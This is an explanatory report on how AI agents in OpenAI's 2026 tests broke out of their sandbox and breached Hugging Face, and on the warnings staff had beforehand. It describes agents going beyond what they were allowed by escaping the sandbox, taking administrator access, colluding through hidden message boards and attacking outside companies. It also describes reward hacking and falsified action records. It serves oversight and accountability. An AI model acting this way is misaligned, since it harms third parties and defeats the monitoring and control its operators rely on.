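# AI agents known to misbehave: ignored warnings, escalation and the responsibility of AI laboratories

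## Warnings, incidents and the power to stop an agent

On 27 June 2026 a security monitoring tool at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flagged AI agents scanning the company's research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a test in progress and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

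OpenAI gave this account itself in a technical report of 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered it the same day. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by agents in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. It puts the likely number above 80, though that figure rests on a personal tally. About half of the incidents reached somebody outside the laboratory. A laboratory's blame for such an incident depends heavily on what its staff had noticed beforehand and whether anyone with the power to stop the work knew about it.

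### Agents, sandboxes and tests without safeguards

An agent is an AI model that works on a task by using tools such as a command line, a browser or other software, with little step-by-step human direction. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness runs the commands in that text, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle, sometimes for hours. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarizes guidance that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued in May 2026. The summary describes agents as able to interpret information, make decisions and act on their own. An agent's access depends much more on the tools and passwords it has than on what its operators intended when they supplied them.

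A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from the internet and other systems. OpenAI's had a deliberate opening. Agents need software packages for programming, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal store, a product called Artifactory, which could fetch them from public sources. The agents got out mainly through this store, though OpenAI described the arrangement as "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the break-in in July.

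Agents work in sandboxes during both training runs and evaluations. In a training run, agents attempt many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely in future. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, without changing it. This difference affects how much a warning matters. Staff can learn about a model they already have from an evaluation that goes wrong, but bad behaviour that earns a reward in training can become habitual in the next version.

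Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. It includes engineers writing code with an unreleased model and researchers experimenting on one. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that a small number of OpenAI staff used and that OpenAI never meant to sell.

The test in progress on 27 June was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without its production classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's work and block dangerous requests and answers. It did so because a laboratory must know what a model can do unprotected before it can judge what protections the model will need. With the classifiers on, a low score might only mean that they had blocked the model.

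Containment then depends on the sandbox and whoever is monitoring it. After the break-in, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its public products, which the agents had been running without, could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each case OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran these preliminary experiments itself and with hindsight. If the results are roughly right, its customers were better protected from its agents than its own research network was.

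### Misalignment and reward hacking

Misalignment is behaviour by a model that its developer or user did not want or ask for. The word does not imply malice. A common form is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend.

OpenAI gives a small example from the training of the models involved in the break-in. The task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own, which is a fair way to work out what a program does. It found a flaw in the setup that let it write files to the library's location, used the flaw to reach the original program, and copied that program into its answer. The copy matched perfectly, so the scoring software gave it full reward, and training strengthened this behaviour.

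That harmed nobody outside the company. Engineers also see such behavior all the time, so it is hard to recognize as a warning. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of such cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and a shortcut is often just what a user wants from an agent. An employee who sees one odd act has to judge whether it is a routine cheat or an early sign of something worse.

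Agents act oddly more often when tasks are difficult. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one explanation for the incident. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package store. An agent trained to persist keeps trying when a task has no honest solution, and after enough attempts, some of them break the rules.

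### Control incidents and near misses

Until 16 October 2026, security staff had no agreed official name for an event in which the agent itself breaks the rules. Three US agencies then introduced one: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA intends their voluntary guidance mainly for agents that laboratories have not yet released and that run with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

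The official term is "super intelligence control incident". The wording follows a recent executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures the operator put in place to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

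In May 2026 OpenAI's agents broke an implicit restriction when they began leaving notes for one another in the package store. They used passwords that OpenAI had issued to them and exploited no flaw, so a security team looking for a stolen password would have found none. Probably nobody had written a rule against leaving notes. But OpenAI had given the agents the store to fetch software, and an operator who puts each agent in its own sandbox plainly does not expect them to exchange messages.

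In a control incident the AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system or its information is the target. NIST slides from May 2026 had made a similar distinction between attacks on AI and harm caused by AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that the distinction matters in practice because a system can be technically secure and still do damage.

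Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, illustrates the difference with a case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy would not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. There was no cyber intrusion to report, since nobody had hacked the model and it had not hacked the department, but the agent had still left its practice environment and entered a real government process.

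To Hugging Face, the break-in was an intrusion by an unknown attacker, but it was also a control incident at OpenAI. OpenAI did not make the connection at first. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

In the guidance, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if the agent was following instructions an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), or if the action came from a hidden trigger someone deliberately built into the model. Hoefer defends this distinction by arguing that a person trying to make a system misbehave is a different problem from a system that departs from its task unprompted. The Mitiga executive calls it a blind spot, and objects that the guidance addresses laboratories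 and leaves out the organizations their agents harm. The objection has some force, even from a firm that sells security, because the owner of a damaged system has to make the same repairs whatever caused the agent's action. But the cause matters a good deal when judging a laboratory, because warnings about an agent's own habits accumulate inside the laboratory, where staff can act on them.

On a plain reading of these definitions, the alert of 27 June concerned a control incident in progress. The responders had already linked the scanning to agents that were using the package store to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. No damage outside OpenAI had come to light, which might suggest a "near miss", but a control incident needs no outside victim, as Hoefer points out. Someone could argue that the incident was not yet "significant", since that word leaves room for judgement.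 The on-call staff also did not have the definition, which the agencies published nearly four months later.

### Who knew, and who could have known

"The company knew" can mean several things, and the OpenAI case contains most of them.

In the plainest case, the warning reached someone who understood it and had the authority to act on it. The on-call responders of 27 June come close, since they had the alert and had found its source. It is less clear whether the final decision was theirs. Axios reports that they determined that stopping was not required, whereas OpenAI writes that they "advised" this, which implies that somebody else could have decided otherwise.

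Sometimes people inside the company knew about a problem but the decision-makers did not. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, about six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or what the agents' messages to one another meant, according to OpenAI.

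Before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, evidence of their misbehavior was on record, but nobody had read it. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and they were highly explicit in it about their attempts to deceive the software that graded them. OpenAI examined millions of these records after the break-in and found that cheating and probing had increased over training runs that contributed to the incident. It believes that the automated monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though nobody can now test this.

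OpenAI describes the whole incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is a fair defence for some of the flaws the agents exploited in the package store, which were new to everyone, including, as far as OpenAI knew, the company that makes the product. It is a weaker defence for the agents' habit of looking for a way out, which staff had seen in May. In the same report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

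So the label applies to a particular fact at a particular date, and one company can be in several of these states at once. The law considers both what a company knew and what it should have known with reasonable care, so not having read a record is a poor excuse.

Outsiders can check a lab's claims about its code more easily than its claims about what it knew. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the agents had behaved. OpenAI was separately reviewing how its own staff respond to such warnings, and had not finished when it published the report.

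### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every case: what the signal was, who had it, who could stop the agent, what those people did, and how long it took to tell those affected.

Signals differ a lot in how much they reveal. At OpenAI they included an automated alert, a team's observation, and the collapse of the package store under the agents' traffic on 4 July. Anyone who needs a service will notice an outage, but a line in an agent's written reasoning goes unnoticed unless a person or a program is reading it.

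To stop an agent, a responder needs both permission and the means to do it. Permission comes from decision rights, which set out in writing who may pause, stop or restart an activity. After the break-in, OpenAI undertook to clarify these rights for cases of misalignment, including who may terminate a run, isolate a system or approve its return to service. It also began building tools that let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent. Without such tools, a responder who has permission may still spend hours working out what to switch off.

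Responding to a misbehaving agent is rarely a simple choice of whether to stop it. People can cut the agent's network access, withdraw a password, repair the flaw and carry on, or keep watching. Each choice depends on a guess about what the agents will try next, and that guess should be judged by what the person knew at the time.

Affected parties have to wait for a laboratory to notice an incident and then for it to tell them. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, 72 days later according to TechRadar, and the police found out in early October. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic noticed. In the Hugging Face case, agents first extracted confidential data from the company's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face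 had found the intrusion itself and announced it publicly.

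## OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Nearly twelve weeks passed between the first unexpected file in OpenAI's package store and the first theft of data from Hugging Face. People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times in that period, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. All times in this section are in UTC.

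| Date (2026) | Event | Who at OpenAI noticed, on its own account |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes an arbitrary file to the package store, the first known case | Nobody |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Nobody |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | An internal team, at about this date |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights over the store | Nobody until 5 July |
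| 27 June | Agents scan the research network | On-call responders, who advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store collapses under the agents' traffic | Incident responders, who take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
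| 19 July | Agents make unusual use of credentials for the store | Security staff, who begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | Security staff, with help from Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the main model involved | |

The agents got out by exploiting flaws in the package store that made it fetch internet pages on their behalf.

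### Broken tasks and a message board

The trouble started with tasks that OpenAI had set up badly. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files on Google Drive, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. After a long search for a workaround, it tried to break into the package store to get online, but failed and left a stray file behind. On 12 May another agent lacked a protein database file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* covers an August talk at Black Hat, a security conference, where two OpenAI employees said the team "accidentally forgot" to upload a file for one task, probably the 12 May one.

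These files were weak warnings. They were stored among many software packages, and OpenAI has not indicated that anyone looked at them at the time. Nobody knew the agents were misbehaving, so they could not have been stopped.

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. This was the most revealing of the early signals, because the board and the internet access together made the July attack possible. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, whether it had the power to halt a training run, or whether it tried. The agents posted their notes with a shared password, which OpenAI began withdrawing only on 5 July, about forty days later.

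The team may have understood less than this suggests. It saw one agent posting, which did not show that many agents were pooling what they learned. The forbidden internet access could also have been either of two kinds. On 26 May, some agents were going online through the package store, while others, in unrelated research, were misusing a gateway that OpenAI had built for controlled browsing. The second group found six access tokens (which work like passwords) that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used these to create a repository on the site and set up a relay there for their web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July break-in. It does not say when it told Hugging Face about the episode.

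### The advice of 27 June

The responders on 27 June recognized the message board and the route into the rest of the network, but they seem to have missed the most serious problem, which was that the agents had obtained administrator rights over the store the previous evening. OpenAI lists that discovery only among the findings of 5 July.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice that the run could continue. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack software, so a responder who traced hacking to ExploitGym might conclude that the test was working. But the agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network, which was not part of the test, and the responders had already worked out how the agents got there.

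The advice had consequences within days. On 29 June the agents began running their own code inside the store, and they kept sharing commands and passwords through it until the store collapsed on 4 July. Stopping the run would probably have removed the agents, though not the administrator accounts they had created and were using.

As far as anyone knew at this point, the problem affected only OpenAI, so the company did not need to notify outsiders, and its own managers were the people who most needed to know.

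### The outage, the repair and the restart

An outage of the store late on 4 July finally interrupted the tests, and an alert the next day brought in incident responders. This time they found unauthorized accounts and added code, which together meant that somebody had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after the security incident was opened, according to OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI also closed the route that the agents had used to become administrators, limited the kinds of request they could send, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

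The rebuild repaired the compromised server quickly and competently, but it did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for such routes. It also wiped the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect, and so removed the clearest sign of that tendency from the working system. On 6 July, within twelve hours of the rebuild, three more attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed.

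OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. This is hard to reconcile with the events of 27 June, when on-call response staff identified the board by its function. Those staff presumably answered to the same leaders, or to people close to them. People in the response organization therefore probably knew about the board a week before the outage, and either the information never reached those leaders or it reached them in a form that did not convey its significance.

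According to Eastland, OpenAI's speakers said the outage led the company to detect that agents had used the store to get online. In its shorter account, OpenAI says the wider implications of the board and of the internet access "were not yet understood". In the first week of July, OpenAI may therefore have known that agents had been online without grasping the implications.

OpenAI has not said who then approved the restart, or what that person had read. If the leaders did not know about the board, the approval rested on the belief that the problem was a software flaw and that OpenAI had fixed it. Researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The earliest runs that outside investigators examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

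### The breach, and how OpenAI found it

By the evening of 8 July, agents had a new message board, where they posted messages as the names of folders they created in the store. On 9 July they broke into a system outside OpenAI for the first time, a test environment that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running on Modal's servers. Fortune (2026), reporting on the Black Hat talk, also dated the Hugging Face hack to 9 July, but the technical report dates the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data to 04:38 on 11 July.

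The agents then went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under thirteen hours. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out that day. It also contacted Modal to have them removed from the customer's environment. Modal therefore heard about the intrusion from another victim, before OpenAI knew anything had happened.

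OpenAI reports no alert of its own during those days. Its agents meanwhile turned back to its internal network, which led to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the package store. This time the responders did stop the tests, beginning at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. By then agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, taken control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model, which had regained administrator access with key material that agents had left behind in an earlier incident and that OpenAI had not disabled.

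Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. Once the two companies shared their findings, the connection was fairly clear. Hugging Face learned who was responsible nine days after the first theft. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

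Shutting down the model took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Although everyone wanted the models off by then, finding them all took nine days from the attribution. A responder on 27 June might have faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

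### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

METR measures the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research works on keeping control of models that may be untrustworthy. METR published their joint work, done at OpenAI's invitation, as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent, and from a copy of the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to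 its conclusions.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these considerations affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each of which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, chiefly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. It had taken the agents only hours to work out how to generate the answers; Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, puts it at under four. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the software would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the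 test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and joined in anyway. This matters for judging the warnings because a person reading the transcripts would not have had to guess the agents' intentions from technical traces.

The counts are less reliable than they appear. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR found several errors in this analysis, expects that others remain, and cannot rule out that the model slanted its summaries in favour of the agents it was describing.

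The larger limitation was the scope OpenAI set for the investigators. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly every transcript dated from 7 July or later. The one exception they mention comes from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator rights on 26 June, which describes finding other agents' bulletin board. They saw nothing from May. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the training of the models and the company's own investigation, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their findings therefore support OpenAI's description of what the agents did in July, but OpenAI is still the only source on which employees knew about it and when.

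### Training that rewarded the exploits

OpenAI is also the only source on how the agents acquired these habits. The research model behind most of the attack was trained in May and June, when agents had the first message board and the unintended route to the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of the limits of a task.

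In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used the browser to give itself the same control, and changed the time directly. The scoring software detected the correct time and gave the same reward it would have given an honest solution.

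OpenAI also measured unauthorized communication between agents during a training run that contributed to the model. The overall rate stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as agents passing data to one another, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the communication began as a spillover from legitimate training, in which some agents learn to divide up work with a tool they are given.

OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in July, and it has published no comparison with a model trained without the faulty tasks, so the size of any effect is uncertain. ExploitGym's extreme difficulty and the large amount of reasoning each agent was allowed clearly mattered as well.

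If the effect was real, though, the late-May observation is more serious, because the agents' first message board developed during training runs, and each further week of training with the same rewards could make the model more likely to misbehave. OpenAI has not said whether anyone raised this point in May.

### Would today's monitoring have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim can be partly tested against the published dates and documents. The system uses chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reviews a model's written reasoning, and usually its actions, for signs of misbehaviour.

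The claim is plausible for detection. The agents described what they were doing in plain terms. METR found that they readily falsified the record of their actions but apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning. Software that reads the reasoning should have detected hundreds of agents discussing how to break into another company.

Hugging Face's data began to leak early on 11 July. On the minimum reading of OpenAI's claim, the page would have arrived exactly one day before, early on 10 July. By then the agents had been online for two days and had already broken into the environment of the Modal customer, the first outside victim, so the page would have come too late to prevent that breach. OpenAI gives no precise time, and the page might have come much earlier.

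The test may also have benefited from hindsight. For its review of the incident, OpenAI used the investigation's findings to make its monitor better at recognizing the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. OpenAI does not make clear whether the system now in use includes those improvements. If it does, the system was tested on behaviour it had already been adjusted to catch, so the result does not show how well it would catch unfamiliar behaviour. The documents also give no false-alarm rate. That rate matters a great deal in a company where agents cheat routinely and tens of thousands of them may be running at once, because responders who receive too many alerts stop treating each one as urgent.

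The records themselves are also in doubt. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts with clear signs that agents had substituted one command for another, so that the transcript did not match what had run. These substitutions were small experiments and easy to spot, but the two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different log from the one the investigators received.

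OpenAI had monitors of this kind before the incident. They covered many of its major training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI does not say whether they covered the training runs in which the first message board appeared. If they did, either the monitors missed the board or people did not act on what they flagged, and either would weaken the claim about July.

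The biggest uncertainty is how people would have responded to the page. On 27 June responders received an alert and correctly identified the message board, but the tests continued. On 19 July responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff to pause the work after a severe alert unless they can quickly show it to be false. A page on 9 July could well have prevented the breach if that rule had been in force, but under the practices of June it might have led only to more advice to carry on.

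### What OpenAI has left out

The technical report describes the agents' actions to the minute but covers the employees' decisions in a handful of sentences. It doesn't name any team or any role more specific than "on-call response staff", give a reason for the advice of 27 June, or quote any internal messages. OpenAI says the report concentrates on technical lessons and leaves the staff's response to a separate, unfinished review. That is a fair reason for the omissions, given that the report was published about six weeks after the breach.

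The two documents OpenAI released on 26 August differ in how much the company concedes. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account for general readers, it writes that they "should have". By writing "should have", OpenAI accepts that somebody fell short of what it expected, whereas "could have" means only that events might have gone differently.

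Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points to another omission, the instructions that OpenAI gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions that a company may use as they are or rewrite, and OpenAI did not answer when asked which it had done. The METR investigators saw the instructions and report that the agents had clear orders to use only one specified weakness in the target software, and a warning that any other method would fail. A missing rule about how to solve the task therefore does not explain the agents' behavior. Neither document prints the full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained anything about staying inside the sandbox.

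WIRED highlighted that employees had noticed the covert message board "months before" the hack. By OpenAI's dates, the interval was about six and a half weeks, which was still ample time to ask an agent's operators what it was doing. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did.

### How the first warning moved back in time

The warnings became public in stages, each showing that the first warning had come earlier than people had thought.

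Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a meeting with journalists on 23 July, saying the investigation was continuing. Two days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

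Much of what outsiders knew at the time came from Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI called the hack unprecedented in a statement for the story. Security Affairs quotes Reuters as reporting that at least a week passed between the model's first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realization that it was responsible for the hack. Staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Three people also told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions.

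Most of this agrees with what OpenAI published a month later. The decisive alert came that weekend, although OpenAI dates the link with Hugging Face to the Monday. The notes were real, but the technical report describes them mainly as messages between agents working at the same time. Reuters' sources were also partly right about later versions, since a different model used leftover material on 19 July. The story differs most from OpenAI's chronology on the delay, which it understated. The delay was "at least a week" measured from the break-in, but nearly eight weeks measured from the behaviour that a team saw in late May.

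The Black Hat talk of 5 August moved the known start of the events back to May. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agents had exploited a flaw in OpenAI's own infrastructure weeks before the attack. Eastland described the message boards as undetected, which may be correct for the first messages. But three weeks later the technical report disclosed that a team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. The August coverage had given no indication that anyone inside the company had noticed anything before the outage.

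In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, reported signs that agents had taken over two user accounts from 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed token on 13 May to look for a missing file. Wiedermann-Moeller and other researchers thought the activity looked like an attempt to test the network for ways in, but stressed that they had no evidence of a successful breach. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings agreed that they matched the agents' known behaviour.

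Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity the researcher flagged. He added that OpenAI was committed to sharing what it learned as its review continued. His reply covered disclosure after the fact, but did not explain why two months of attempts on Hugging Face's site, some of them through a gateway OpenAI controlled, set off no alarm.

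## Employees who warned OpenAI, and the protection they have

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The New York Times reported this on 29 September 2026 in Frenkel, Volz and Freedman's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. OpenAI's technical report mentions no warnings to executives, only ones that reached an unnamed team and the incident responders.

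### The evidence for the emails

The investigation, which DT Next reprinted in full, relies partly on documents and partly on people it does not name.

| Claim | Basis the article gives |
|---|---|
| Two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring of model tests | Messages the reporters viewed |
| Executives answered that the tests had to proceed quickly to keep release dates | None stated |
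| OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards | The two employees, unnamed |
| Staff asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software that managed day-to-day safety | Messages the reporters viewed |
| OpenAI brushed such questions aside or acted on them too slowly | Two unnamed employees |
| Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions | Unnamed employees |

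The emails are therefore well supported, but the executives' answer is less so. The reporters call the emails "exchanges" between employees and executives, so they may well have seen the reply, but they don't say whether they did. They also don't print the emails, date them more precisely than "months before", or name the executives who answered. Brockman and Stuckey handled security, but that doesn't show that either of them wrote the reply.

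If the article is correct, the executives read the warning, gave a reason and overruled it, so the headline's word "ignored" is not quite right. Overruling the warning is arguably worse for OpenAI than never reading it, because the executives cannot plead ignorance.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. In the published reply, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the executives. The Times, as it discloses in the article, is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its wording with some care.

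### General warnings and reports of a particular act

An employee's warning that the company is not watching its tests closely enough is general, whereas the alert of 27 June concerned particular agents that were scanning OpenAI's network at the time.

A general warning proves that the recipient knew about a weakness, but not that they knew of any agent misbehaving or expected one to attack another company. Its weight depends on how closely it matches what later went wrong. Here the match is close, because the emails concerned tests of what new models could do, and the breach happened during such tests, which OpenAI's automated monitors did not cover. OpenAI extended its monitoring afterwards, so it was evidently capable of better monitoring.

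In the executives' defence, somebody in any large company thinks the monitoring is inadequate. Many such warnings turn out to be wrong, but after an accident reporters find the email that was right. The decision to carry on was easier to justify if the two employees named no particular test or missing control, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they did without reading the emails. Whether the emails would prove recklessness is a separate legal question, which depends on what the executives understood about the risk.

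Older, general warnings at OpenAI were right about a weakness but did not predict the event. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of those staff raised them with top leaders and the board, and came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. They mainly feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal OpenAI's technology.

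Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, and that researchers often modified them without always testing the changes. Their account supports the claim that OpenAI neglected its sandboxes, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone foresaw agents getting out, as they did in July, because these people were worried about attackers getting in. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and its spokesperson Elana Widmann said it invests heavily in security.

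A report of a particular act proves more than a general warning because it shows what somebody knew on a given date. Acting on it may also require only a fairly small decision, such as stopping one run, while a general warning may require a new monitoring system or a later release. Refusing to act on the report is therefore harder to excuse. But staff can only report what they see. A manager who dismisses a complaint about monitoring because nobody has reported a serious incident is using circular reasoning, since poor monitoring would also explain the lack of reports.

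No published account connects the two employees with the team that saw an agent using the message board in late May. If the emails came first and someone told the executives what the team had seen, the executives should have remembered the emails.

### How OpenAI received reports from outsiders

The Times also spoke to outside researchers who had found ordinary software flaws at OpenAI. Their experience shows how OpenAI handled unwelcome news, but it is not evidence of what the company knew about its agents.

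In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. According to NDTV, they had broken into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. In Slack messages seen by The Times, Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. Some irritation is understandable when strangers enter employees' accounts, but the researchers had also shown OpenAI a serious vulnerability. Stuckey later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

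In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, says the report stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all responded. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

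Pusateri said that OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. That is consistent with Wardle's account only if "immediate" is measured from when the right engineers received the report. OpenAI's staff seem to have been helpful once they knew, so the fault lay in how the company handled incoming reports. Wardle got around that because he had friends at the company.

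Two cases journalists selected cannot show how OpenAI treats reports in general, and Hacktron, as a security company, gains from the publicity. OpenAI has since raised the programme's rewards. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* quotes a company post of 3 November announcing that OpenAI had more than quadrupled rewards for critical findings and was offering up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. Higher rewards will probably attract more reports, so reading them promptly will matter more.

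### Where an employee can take a warning

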